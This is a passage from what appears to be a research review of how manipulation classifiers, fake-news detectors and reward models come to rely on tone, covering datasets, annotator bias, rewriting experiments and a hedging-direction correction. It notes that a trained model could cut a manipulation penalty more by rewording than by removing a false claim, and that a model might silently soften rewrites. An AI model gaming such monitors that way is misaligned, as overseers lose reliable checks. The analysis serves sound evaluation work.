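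The random sample lets calm manipulation into ReaMent's data, whereas MentalManip had no way to include it. But it also brings back the risk of a confound. Dialogues that the search did not flag are probably manipulative less often than those it did, so the phrases may predict the label better in ReaMent than in MentalManip. A developer could measure this by training a classifier on phrase matches alone. If that classifier did nearly as well as one trained on full dialogues, the full-dialogue classifier's high score would be little evidence that it recognises manipulation.

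### How people and models judge the examples

Annotators who read only a transcript cannot tell honest alarm from faked alarm any better than a classifier can. They have to infer what the speaker knows and wants, and tone is one of the few clues they have. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a speaker urges a frightened partner to become closer and says "There's nothing in the world to worry about." The annotator labelled this manipulative, with a confidence of 4 out of 5. The judgement is sensible, because the speaker gives no grounds for such certainty. But a model trained on the label may learn to link manipulation with confident words more easily than with missing grounds.

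Seventeen college students labelled the MentalManip dialogues, with three students labelling each dialogue. Their agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative was 0.596 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some reported that long sessions had made them oversensitive to manipulation. If tired annotators react to particular phrases, their mistakes will be systematic, and a classifier can learn them as if they were part of the task.

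Developers often reduce label noise by keeping only the texts on which all annotators agreed. In MentalManip, this leaves 2,915 of 4,000 dialogues. This filter could strengthen a style confound. If annotators agree more readily about a speaker who shouts threats than about one who quietly withholds a fact, the filter would remove calm manipulation from the data. Comparing the wording of the kept and discarded dialogues would show whether this happened.

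Judgements can also pass from one dataset to the next. Gao and colleagues accepted annotators for ReaMent only if they matched the existing labels on at least 85 of 100 MentalManip dialogues. This test keeps out careless annotators, but it also selects people who share the earlier students' judgements, including any tendency to treat tone as a sign of manipulation. Agreement among the 12 who passed was 0.52, slightly lower than in MentalManip.

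Training data can also include judgements made by language models. Gao and colleagues trained small models partly on explanations that a larger model had written for the correct label. In one explanation they print, the first reason given for why a dialogue is not manipulative is "Lack of emotional appeal". A small model trained on explanations like this learns to treat unemotional wording as evidence against manipulation, and it could easily come to treat emotional wording as evidence for it.

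The larger model also wrote extra training dialogues. It combined two dialogues that had the same label, considered why they had it, and revised the result to fit the label better. If the model associates manipulation with emotional speech, its revisions could make the new manipulative dialogues more emotional than the originals. Three evaluators checked 200 of the new dialogues, and at least two agreed that the label still held in 186 of them. This is good evidence that the labels survived but little evidence about style, because a dialogue can keep its label while its tone becomes more stereotyped.

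### The DeepMind study

Akbulut and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of an LLM judge's labels with human ones. Their judge did far worse on edge cases than on clear ones. Experts who reviewed a few of the edge cases agreed with it only weakly, though more than they agreed with lay raters. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge captured the cues more consistently, if conservatively, but such weak agreement is poor support for this. Classifiers trained on the lay labels and on the judge's labels could differ considerably, and a developer would have no clear way to tell which was better.

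The judge evidently does not flag ordinary helpful text very often. In simulated conversations where the model only helped a user make up their mind about a policy, the judge found a cue in 1.9% of responses. The rate was 22.3% when the model had a covert goal and 64.5% when it was also instructed to use the cues. But helping someone weigh up a rail project rarely calls for alarmed language, so the test provides little evidence of how often the judge flags honest warnings.

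The study also compared the judge's labels with effects on real people. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a public policy issue in conversations of at least five exchanges with participants. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model wanted when the conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so when the model had maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information, although all of these cues count as manipulative.

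The study does not show that frightening wording makes messages less persuasive. It did not compare the same message with and without such wording, so it does not isolate the effect of style. The model may have used frightening wording when a participant was already resisting, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. A lack of effect would not make the labels wrong either, since an attempt at manipulation can fail.

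The experimental comparison is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned participants to conditions at random. Telling the model to use manipulative cues more than tripled their frequency. Among participants who were neutral or already leaned the model's way, 56% ended with a markedly stronger belief when the model had this instruction, compared with 55% when it had only the covert goal. At least for public policy, the number of cues poorly predicted how much a model changed people's minds. Even here, though, the instructions changed the content of the arguments as well as their wording.

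### What detectors get wrong on these datasets

A detector that relied on forceful style would flag heated but honest conversations and miss calm manipulation. Early results with GPT-4 seemed to conflict. Wang and colleagues stressed false positives, with GPT-4 wrongly flagging 312 of 899 non-manipulative dialogues. In *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, Ma, Na and colleagues (2024) stressed false negatives. On a sample of the same dataset, GPT-4 missed 187 manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged 96 non-manipulative ones, and they described the false negative rate as about twice the false positive rate.

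These results are much the same when the counts are converted to rates. GPT-4 missed 187 manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged 96 others, but the sample contained more than twice as many manipulative dialogues as others. It therefore missed about 31% of the manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged about 36% of the rest, close to the 35% that follows from the earlier count. A generally weak detector could also make both kinds of error about a third of the time, so the totals cannot show whether style was responsible.

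Ma and colleagues tried to improve detection by focusing on intent. They had GPT-4 summarize what each speaker was trying to achieve, then use the summaries to decide whether the dialogue was manipulative. Accuracy rose from 0.677 to 0.726. Misses fell by 57 and false positives rose by 14, so part of the change came from the model flagging more dialogues, whether or not they were manipulative. GPT-4 also had to infer intent from the transcript, where tone may again influence the result.

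Newer models still have this problem. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5 Chat, a 2025 model, on film dialogues from MentalManip, web-video dialogues from ReaMent, and courtroom exchanges from a third dataset. The table gives error rates for both studies; those for GPT-5 Chat are calculated from its published precision and recall and the test set sizes.

| Model and texts | Manipulative texts missed | Other texts wrongly flagged |
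|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, film (Ma and colleagues) | 31% | 36% |
| GPT-4 with intent summaries, film (Ma and colleagues) | 21% | 41% |
| GPT-5 Chat, film (Gao and colleagues) | 4% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Chat, web video (Gao and colleagues) | 6% | 85% |
| GPT-5 Chat, courtroom (Gao and colleagues) | 54% | 5% |

GPT-5 Chat flagged nearly everything in films and videos as manipulative, yet missed more than half of the manipulation in court. The model may rely on tone, which would make it less likely to flag formal courtroom speech. But the datasets also differ in subject matter and perhaps in how strictly annotators applied the label. Separating these explanations would require rewriting the courtroom exchanges in heated language and testing the model again.

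Fine-tuning helped. Phi-3.5-Mini, a much smaller model that Gao and colleagues trained with their full method, wrongly flagged 23% of the non-manipulative web-video dialogues and missed 17% of the manipulative ones. But its training and test dialogues came from the same collection, so some of this advantage may come from that collection's own phrases and labelling habits.

Gao and colleagues think their method makes a model attend less to surface wording, and they give two examples. In one, a small model trained with an older method labelled a casual chat manipulative. Its explanation cited "emotional language" and an expression of thanks, and they blame the error on superficial cues such as "emotionally colored expressions". Their own model correctly labelled the chat non-manipulative. In the other, their model correctly flagged a speech from a film about mutants, which the older method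 had missed. But the first reason it gave was an appeal to emotions, with the phrase "the road to survival" as evidence. Two examples cannot settle the question, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

### How a good classifier can end up flagging style

Even the best possible classifier for a dataset can flag honest warnings if forceful style predicts the label better than content does.

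Suppose half of the 1,000 texts in a training set are manipulative, and that 80% of the manipulative texts and 20% of the others are forceful, the same imbalance that the phrase search produced. The classifier also has a content check that looks for a fault, such as a claim that the inspection log contradicts. The check reports a fault in 70% of the manipulative texts and 30% of the others, which makes it about as good as GPT-4 was on film dialogues. Suppose also that the check's result is independent of style within each class, so it reports faults equally often in forceful and calm texts of the same class.

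Then 500 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 280 manipulative texts are forceful and have a reported fault, compared with 500 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 30 non-manipulative texts. A text of this kind is therefore manipulative with probability 280/310, or 90%. The other rows of the table follow the same way. The last column shows where the four bridge messages would fall if the check got each one right.

| Kind of text | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Probability of manipulation | Bridge message |
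|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forceful, fault reported | 280 | 30 | 90% | Faked alarm |
| Forceful, no fault reported | 120 | 70 | 63% | Honest alarm |
| Calm, fault reported | 70 | 120 | 37% | Faked all-clear |
| Calm, no fault reported | 30 | 280 | 10% | Honest memo |

A classifier that flags every text with a manipulation probability above 50% flags exactly the forceful texts. It flags the honest alarm, which passed the content check, and misses the faked all-clear, which failed it. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as if it ignored the content check. No classifier with the same two pieces of information can do better on this data, so a larger model or longer training would not help.

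The check affects the probabilities less than style does. Rewording a forceful text calmly lowers its probability by 53 percentage points, whereas removing the fault lowers it by 27. If a developer uses the score as a manipulation penalty, rewording therefore reduces the penalty more than removing the fault does. The check would have to be more reliable than style for content to decide the verdict. If it reported a fault in 90% of manipulative texts and 10% of others, a calm text with a reported fault would score 69% and a forceful text without one 31%, and the classifier would flag exactly the texts with a reported fault.

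Cues are rarely independent in real data. Forceful manipulators might also make cruder false claims, for example, which would change the figures. The general point still holds, because a model trained to predict labels gives most weight to whatever predicts them best, and wording is often easier to assess than truth.

### When manipulation is rare

MentalManip and ReaMent are more than two-thirds manipulative, and the training set in the example is half manipulative. In real use, manipulation is likely to be much rarer. Suppose the developer applies the classifier from the example to 1,000 reports, 20 of which (2%) are manipulative, without changing the threshold. The classifier flags 16 of the 20 manipulative reports, since 80% of them are forceful. It also flags 20% of the other 980, which is 196. Only 16 of its 212 flags, or about 7.5%, are right. Accuracy is still 80%, the same as in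 testing, so the developer could not have predicted this from the test accuracy alone.

The scores are still calculated as if half of all texts were manipulative, which is part of the problem. If the developer recalculates them for a rate of 2%, a forceful report has a 16% probability of being manipulative if it has a reported fault and about 3% if it doesn't. No text would reach the 50% threshold, so the classifier would flag nothing.

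The developer could instead flag only reports that are both forceful and faulty. That would produce 70 flags, about 11 of them correct. The honest alarm would not be flagged as long as the check found no fault in it. The classifier would miss the other nine manipulative reports, including every calm one.

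## What rewriting experiments show about detectors

When forceful style correlates with the manipulation label in the training data, a classifier can learn style as a shortcut, but the data alone cannot show whether it did. Rewriting a text in a different style can test this. The honest memo and the honest alarm make the same case and differ only in wording, so they have the same correct label. If a classifier flags the alarm but passes the memo, the wording must have caused the difference.

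No published study appears to reword honest and manipulative messages while keeping their claims fixed, then count how often a manipulation or persuasion classifier changes its label. Jiang and colleagues came closest, but they kept the reply fixed and changed the customer's circumstances. The nearest evidence on rewording comes from misinformation detectors, which label news as real or fake. That task is related, but the results may not fully apply to manipulation.

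### What can go wrong in a rewrite

The argument fails if the rewrite changes more than wording. Emotion words are the easiest feature to change alone, since deleting "appalling" doesn't change what the text claims about the crack. The other features carry some content. "There is no doubt about it" describes the strength of the evidence, "tonight" is part of the recommendation, and the mention of the school bus is partly a claim about what could happen.

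The instructions given to the rewriting model can limit unintended changes. *MANTIS* (2026), a method for stress-testing fake news detectors, includes prompts for changing only emotional expression. The model may not add facts, victims or consequences, or change how certain the article sounds. Any added emotion must also suit the event, so an article about a disaster may become sadder but not more exciting.

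A model told to change only an article's tone may also change its claims, so someone has to compare the versions. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026) describes a typical procedure. GPT-4o rewrote articles to express emotions such as joy, anger or sadness, each rewrite kept the original's label, and the researchers inspected a sample by hand. They found the main claims "generally preserved" but acknowledge that tone and facts may change together outside the laboratory.

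If one language model writes every emotional version, those versions will share phrases and sentence structures that model tends to use, and a detector may react to these instead of the emotion. Having the same model rewrite each text in its original tone is a useful control, because any change in the detector's output then comes from the rewriting.

Finally, some verdicts change even when the text stays the same. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, re-ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on 249 real articles that it had classified as fake. Although Lai had set the model's randomness to zero, 94 of the verdicts (38%) changed. An experimenter who rewrote those articles and ran the model once might have attributed all 94 changes to the new wording.

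### Neutral and emotional versions of the same news

In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026), Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth had a language model rewrite news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing any facts. The articles came from two standard collections, GossipCop (celebrity news) and PolitiFact (politics). The researchers then asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, whether each version was real or fake.

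Both positive and negative tones made articles look fake to the model. The researchers had expected this of a negative tone, but they had expected a positive tone to make articles look real. The table gives the share of articles the model called fake, calculated from the researchers' counts of changed verdicts. GossipCop had 792 real and 792 fake test articles, and PolitiFact had 45 of each.

| Version | GossipCop, real | GossipCop, fake | PolitiFact, real | PolitiFact, fake |
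|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 34% | 0% | 49% |
| Neutral | 20% | 25% | 11% | 36% |
| Positive | 51% | 55% | 27% | 56% |
| Negative | 54% | 64% | 29% | 67% |

On GossipCop, emotional wording raised the false positive rate from a fifth to more than half. The model also caught more of the fake articles, but only because it became more likely to label any article fake. With neutral wording, more of the fake articles passed as real. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that the model associates a neutral tone with professional reporting.

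A single changed verdict proves little, because neutral rewriting also changes many. It changed the verdict on 159 of the 792 real GossipCop articles, but 81 of these became false positives and 78 stopped being false positives, so the false positive rate barely moved. Negative rewriting created 299 false positives and removed 27, and this imbalance is the evidence that emotion matters.

An expert in misinformation compared 30 rewrites with their originals, ten for each tone. The facts were intact in all ten neutral rewrites but in only seven of the negative ones, mostly because the rewriting model had made quotations gloomier. Some of the "real" articles in the negative set were therefore no longer entirely true. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Llama never saw the originals, so a changed quotation could affect its verdict only by sounding implausible. With only ten articles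 per tone, however, a method that corrupted a quarter of its neutral rewrites would still pass this check about one time in 18. The instruction in *MANTIS* to change only the publisher's narration, and not quotations, should prevent most of these errors.

Tahmasebi and colleagues also rewrote the positive, negative and neutral versions a second time, making them all neutral. The model's F1 score on these texts stayed within two points of its score on the first neutral set. The final tone therefore seems to matter more than the tone of the first rewrite, although every version still carried whatever marks rewriting leaves.

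A neutral tone does not make every detector more likely to classify an article as real. SheepDog, an existing detector trained on articles in altered styles, classified 93% of the real GossipCop articles and 96% of the fake ones as fake after they were rewritten in a neutral tone. It may have been reacting to traces of machine rewriting, but the experiment did not test for that. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new detector will be biased in the same direction as Llama.

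### Confident mistakes on sensational text

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested three small open models on PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN, a collection that mixes real news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. They used existing GPT-3.5 rewrites in four tones. Objective and neutral versions did little harm to accuracy, which rose slightly on GossipCop. Sensational and "emotionally triggering" versions cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original value.

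Half the articles were fake, so a model that gave every article the same verdict would score 50%. The models' accuracy on ordinary test articles ran from 58.5% to 88.7%, so a fall to 50% would leave them with between 0.85 and 0.56 of their original accuracy. The observed range is almost the same. Sensational wording may therefore have removed most of the models' ability to tell real from fake, probably by making everything look fake. Singh and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they did not test it by reporting errors on real and fake articles separately.

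They also measured whether the models knew when they were likely to be wrong. Their measure, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into groups by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ number of verdicts) × |accuracy − confidence|.

A model that is 95% confident in every verdict but right only 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.35. Objective and neutral rewrites changed this error by between −0.03 and +0.10, while sensational and emotional rewrites raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. On the sensational and emotional rewrites, the models became much less accurate, but their confidence did not fall to match. A developer who sent only low-confidence flags to a human reviewer would miss many of these mistakes.

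To see where the confidence came from, the researchers decoded each model's provisional answer after every layer. On the original articles, the models became overconfident in the upper layers, and the last few layers partly corrected this. On the sensational versions, that correction largely failed. This result shows where in the network the problem occurs, but not which words trigger it.

A harsher test rewrote real articles in the style of tabloids and fake ones in the style of CNN or the New York Times. The most damaging version reduced every model's accuracy to between 31% and 41% on every collection, which is worse than guessing. A detector that ignored style would have no reason to score below 50%, so style must often have influenced the models' classifications more than content did.

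Singh and colleagues name two weaknesses in their study. One generator wrote all the rewrites, and its sensational prose may be unusually uniform. The models may also handle such prose badly on any task. Asking them to name the topics of the same articles would help settle this. If they still named the topics correctly, the problem would be specific to judging truth.

The results for neutral wording also conflict. Tahmasebi and colleagues found that Llama's accuracy on GossipCop fell from 57% to 52% on neutral versions, the same drop as on positive ones, whereas Singh and colleagues found no loss on the same collection with a closely related model. The two experiments used different rewriting prompts, which may explain the conflict. Both fit the view that emotional wording makes small prompted models more likely to label a text as fake, but they give much less reason to expect that neutral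 wording won't lower accuracy.

### What fine-tuned detectors learn

Prompted models get their associations from general training, but a fine-tuned detector can also learn new ones from its own dataset. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily this happens by tying a feature to the label in training and changing the pairing in the test. For example, in training most misinformation might be negative in tone and most real news positive, with the reverse in the test.

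The first experiment tied sentiment to the label by selecting from existing texts. DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model than Llama, reached 89.7% accuracy on Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, after training on a random sample. After training on a selected sample of the same size, it reached only 31.0%. The effect varied widely between collections. Accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 90.2% on a set of tweets about vaccines, and it rose on GossipCop.

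In another experiment, they used Llama-3-8B to rewrite the texts and so create the pairing. The table shows average accuracy over 16 datasets.

| Detector | Original texts | Positive or negative | Formal or informal | General rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained | 80.2% | 19.2% | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| BERT, trained | 78.1% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3, prompted | 58.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 54.8% |
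| Mistral, prompted | 53.9% | 51.9% | 54.3% | 52.6% |

A score of 6.7% means the detector was wrong about nearly every text, as it would be if it had learned the style and almost nothing else. Wan and colleagues checked this by training DeBERTa on misinformation labels tied to sentiment, then giving it two ordinary sentiment-classification tests. Its accuracy on those tests improved by up to 26.7%, although it had not been trained to classify sentiment.

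The experiment shows what a detector learns when researchers deliberately create a strong pairing between tone and label. It doesn't measure how much detectors rely on tone when they learn from ordinary data, where the pairing is usually weaker. The results are best read as a warning about datasets such as the hypothetical one in which a phrase search made 80% of the manipulative examples forceful.

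The last column matters for every experiment that uses machine rewrites. The prompts asked for a general rewording and specified no tone, yet the trained detectors' performance still collapsed, apparently because the rewriting model's style was distinctive enough to serve as a shortcut. Wan and colleagues also found that the model sometimes refused to rewrite misinformation, especially when asked to imitate an author of a certain age or gender. A refusal left in the data would be an almost perfect clue to the label. The same could happen with manipulation, since a model trained to be harmless may refuse to reword a manipulative message or soften it without saying so.

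The prompted models' accuracy barely changed, which seems to contradict the results of Singh and colleagues. It held steady partly because the models had been given none of the rigged training data and started only a little above 50%, so they had little accuracy to lose. The sentiment test also compared positive texts with negative ones. On GossipCop, both tones had made Llama more likely to label articles fake, to a similar degree, so this comparison would largely miss a general bias against emotion.

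Even before these models existed, researchers suspected that detectors judge by tone. Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, asked whether fact-checking models were really "gut-checking". The models had to label a claim true, false or mixed, given the claim and ten search results about it. Earlier research had found that such models did as well or better without the claim, which suggests that they were judging how the search results sounded.

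Kelk and colleagues removed possible style signals to see whether the models would start to use the claim. Before this, a BERT-based model given the claim had an F1 of 0.295 on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, slightly lower than without the claim. When they kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives, its F1 rose to 0.340, which was 0.046 higher than without the claim. On claims from PolitiFact, including the claim never helped, whatever they removed.

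These scores are all low for a choice between three labels, and the method is cruder than a rewrite. Keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives deletes "not", so "the pin is not cracked" loses its meaning along with its style. The best Snopes score, 0.344, came from a model that was also given information about how intense the emotion words were. Emotion evidently helped predict the labels in this data, which is why a detector would learn to use it.

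### Alarming words with no calm synonym

Some alarming words are just the names of things. Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, tested four language models on tweets from the start of Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine. Propaganda detection is closer to manipulation detection than fake news detection is, because a propagandist can use true claims. But the researchers analysed errors on 200 test tweets and did not rewrite any.

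Before fine-tuning, the models often labelled tweets that were not propaganda as "Emotional & Loaded Persuasion" or as an attempt to deflect. These errors were associated with words such as "threat", "destroy" and "bomb". Words like "war" and "Russia" were common in both mislabelled and correctly classified tweets, but the mislabelled ones used more intense vocabulary, including "genocide", "terrorist" and references to Nazis, even when they were reporting or criticising such language.

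Fine-tuning on 210 tweets sharply reduced these errors. Most of the remaining errors involved heated tweets, such as explicit accusations of genocide, which are also hard for people to classify. The models evidently didn't need to rely on the vocabulary as heavily as they did at first. However, 200 test tweets from one war are too few to show how well the improvement would hold elsewhere.

The word counts cannot prove that the vocabulary caused the errors, because a tweet that mentions genocide also differs in content from one that doesn't. Rewriting the style would not easily resolve this. A report that a bomb destroyed a school can leave out "appalling", but replacing "bomb" and "destroyed" with calmer words would make it vaguer or false. The same is true of "cracked" and "danger" in the bridge alarm. A classifier that reacts to such words penalises text for its subject, and would keep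 producing false positives no matter how soberly the overseer's system learned to write.

### Sober rewrites that did not help

The clearest evidence against a simple style explanation comes from Lai, who also tested the most recent models. Lai compared real entertainment gossip from GossipCop with real hard news from the same source, such as court proceedings. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 labeled the gossip fake considerably more often than the hard news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely labeled either fake. Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the real gossip articles as hard news, which should have reduced the false positives if the gossipy style were causing them.

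| Model | Hard news called fake | Gossip called fake | Gossip sample, original | Gossip sample, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.4% | 17.5% | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.1% | 20.9% | 11 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The rewrites did not reduce the number of false positives for any model. With DeepSeek, they corrected three false positives but introduced three others. With GPT-5.2, they corrected two and introduced seven. An imbalance at least that large would occur about 18% of the time if rewriting were equally likely to correct or introduce a false positive. The sample is too small to show that sober wording increases GPT-5.2's false positives, but there is no sign that it reliably reduces them.

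The rewrites changed much more than style, though. They cut the average article from 231 words to 139, and scored an average of only 0.52 on a measure of how many names of people, places and organisations survived. A story about a celebrity's divorce that omits who filed, or where, gives a model less evidence that it is true. This loss of detail could have cancelled out any benefit from the sober tone. Lai reviewed ten of the rewrites by hand and judged nine faithful enough for a diagnostic test. Lai describes the result as evidence against an explanation based on style alone, but it leaves open whether style plays a part.

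Lai then looked at the reasons the models gave for 85 of their false positives. In about a third, the reason was that private life is hard to verify. Another quarter seemed to treat entertainment journalism as unreliable in general, and a further 7% combined the two. If these are the real reasons, changing the tone of an article would not remove them. When Lai told DeepSeek to act as an entertainment fact-checker and judge only the specific claims, it corrected 77 of 155 false positives. In a smaller trial with GPT-5.2, the same instruction corrected 3 of 33 and created 7 new ones.

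Most of the rewriting evidence comes from models with seven or eight billion parameters. The low rates for Claude and Gemini are a reason not to generalise from those smaller models, but they don't show that Claude and Gemini ignore style. Lai checked only DeepSeek's detection of fake articles, and it caught about half. Without that check, a low rate is hard to interpret, because a model can avoid false positives by calling almost nothing fake. GossipCop is also an old collection, so the large models' training data may have covered the events. A model trained on news of a couple's divorce could classify a report about it without relying on tone.

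### From false news to manipulation

Language models treat emotional wording as a sign of misinformation when there is little other evidence, and this is the finding most likely to apply to manipulation classifiers. Developers build those classifiers from the same kinds of model, using the same prompting and fine-tuning methods. It would be surprising if they didn't show a similar tendency, particularly since descriptions of manipulation often mention emotion. The size of the effect does not generalize, because it varied so much between models, datasets and rewriting prompts even within misinformation detection.

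Better knowledge of the facts may help less in detecting manipulation than in checking news. A news story can be compared with court records or other reports, which may already be in a large model's training data. The training data won't include a pin that cracked last night. Like the gossip stories that DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 distrusted, the honest alarm has no public confirmation yet. Even an inspection log would show only whether the crack is real, not what the system believed.

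A manipulation classifier could therefore ignore style completely and still fail to distinguish honest alarm from faked alarm. A rewriting experiment would not reveal this failure because it measures only whether wording changes the classifier's output, so even a classifier that never flagged anything would pass.

Rewriting experiments are harder to design for manipulation than for fake news. A true news story stays true however emotionally someone tells it, so its label survives any rewrite that preserves the facts. With manipulation, a change of tone can change the correct label. If a rewrite calls a rattling handrail "appalling" in order to get a bridge closed, the message may have become manipulative, and a classifier would then be right to flag it. Rewriting manipulative messages in a calmer tone is safer when the manipulation lies in a false claim, since a faked alarm is still deceptive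 when written like a memo. It fails when the manipulation lies in the pressure, because a calm version of a guilt trip may no longer be a guilt trip.

A direct test could avoid most of these problems by starting with honest warnings about serious dangers, where strong wording is proportionate. Two language models would each write a calm and a forceful version of every warning, and people with access to the facts would confirm that both versions were accurate and fair. The experimenter would run the classifier on each version more than once to measure how often its verdict changes on the same text. If the classifier wrongly flagged 15% of the warnings only in the forceful version and 5% only in the calm version, about 155 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

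## Why ordinary reward models favour confident language

A developer who uses a manipulation penalty usually subtracts it from a reward model's score, so both affect how the trained model writes. Reward models trained on general preferences also have style biases, and they often score a hedged answer below the same answer without the hedge. The concern about manipulation classifiers is the opposite, that they penalise confident language. The evidence comes from studies of reward models and LLM judges that score answers for quality or correctness, none of which tested a manipulation classifier.

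### How choices between answers become a score

The scores that a reward model learns from raters' choices usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, as Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. This makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

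Training adjusts the reward model to make raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose 100 raters compare "The pin is cracked through" with "I think the pin is cracked through", and 60 choose the first. The best fit scores the first ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 higher than the second. If 90 raters chose it, the gap would be about 2.2. The data don't include the raters' reasons, so a preference for direct answers raises the score in the same way as a concern for accuracy.

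The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so a developer setting a penalty has to compare it with the difference between two answers' scores.

Even raters who do not care about wording could produce a bias against hedges if hedged answers are wrong more often. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave multiple-choice questions to nine language models from 2023 and prompted them to express their confidence. Hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers with a certainty marker. A rater who always picked the correct answer from these would reject hedged answers more often than confident ones. The hedge would then be a confound, as urgency can be in manipulation data, and a reward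 model that relied on it would give lower scores to correct answers that contain hedges. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that preference data alone may not be enough to distinguish such a feature from one that raters care about.

### What raters chose

Zhou and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias in four preference datasets that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Certainty markers were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with certainty markers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

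The two texts in each of these pairs differ in more than their hedges, so some of the hedged texts may have lost because they were worse. The reward model's scores are more direct evidence. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with short responses built from 30 common phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements averaged 4.03, responses with certainty markers 0.82, and responses with hedges −1.86.

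If those scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 5.89 between the plain and hedged versions corresponds to a predicted probability of more than 99% that a rater would choose the plain one. The raters' actual preference for plain versions was much weaker. Part of the difference probably comes from the test, since the opening phrase makes up almost all of what the model scores in a very short response. Even so, a small preference in the data can evidently accompany a large difference in score.

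Zhou and colleagues found that models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than certainty markers before training on human feedback, and more certainty markers than hedges after it. This is odd if raters and reward models both prefer plain statements to ones with certainty markers. Training may have mostly removed hedges, which would leave certainty markers in the majority even if nothing had encouraged them.

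### Hedged and direct versions of the same answer

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, held the answer fixed and changed only the hedge. They took questions from four collections covering school mathematics, general knowledge, academic subjects and mixed reasoning tasks. The direct version of an answer read "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Doing this for a correct and an incorrect answer gives four responses, which a good reward model should rank as follows:

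correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ incorrect and hedged ≥ incorrect and direct.

The last step is based on the idea that a mistake does less harm when it comes with a warning. Overall, all five reward models instead preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged one. The only exception was the Allen Institute's model on one set of general-knowledge questions, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

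In the second step, Fein and colleagues measured how often each model scored the correct answer above an incorrect, direct one. This accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer included the hedge. In the table, the preference rates are simple averages over the four collections, and "corrected" refers to a repair described below.

| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to direct wrong answer: original | Corrected | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged: original | Corrected |
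|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

Zhou and colleagues had tested only the DeBERTa model, the oldest and weakest of the five. The newer models have a stronger bias, so better reward modelling has not removed the problem. The best of them, Skywork Llama 8B, led a standard leaderboard for reward models at the time.

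A reward model might prefer a direct wrong answer simply because it misclassifies the answer as correct. To check for this, Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the model ranked the unhedged answers correctly. Skywork Llama 8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the collection, when it had ranked the answers correctly, and in 87% to 100% when it had ranked them wrongly. Its preference for direct answers therefore depended little on whether it could identify the correct answer.

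The experiment covers only hedges in which the assistant admits doubt about its own answer. The honest memo's "the span may fail under traffic" instead describes an uncertain risk. A reward model might treat these two kinds of hedge differently. Testing this would require comparing the memo's score with that of a version in which "will fail" replaces "may fail".

### Removing the hedging direction

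The correction by Fein and colleagues works inside the reward model and needs no retraining. Just before it produces a score, the model represents the whole text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers recorded h for many hedged answers and for the same answers without the hedge. They averaged each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, along which hedged and direct texts differ. For any new text, they then subtract the part of h that lies along p:

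h_new = h − α(p·h)p,

where α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes that part completely.

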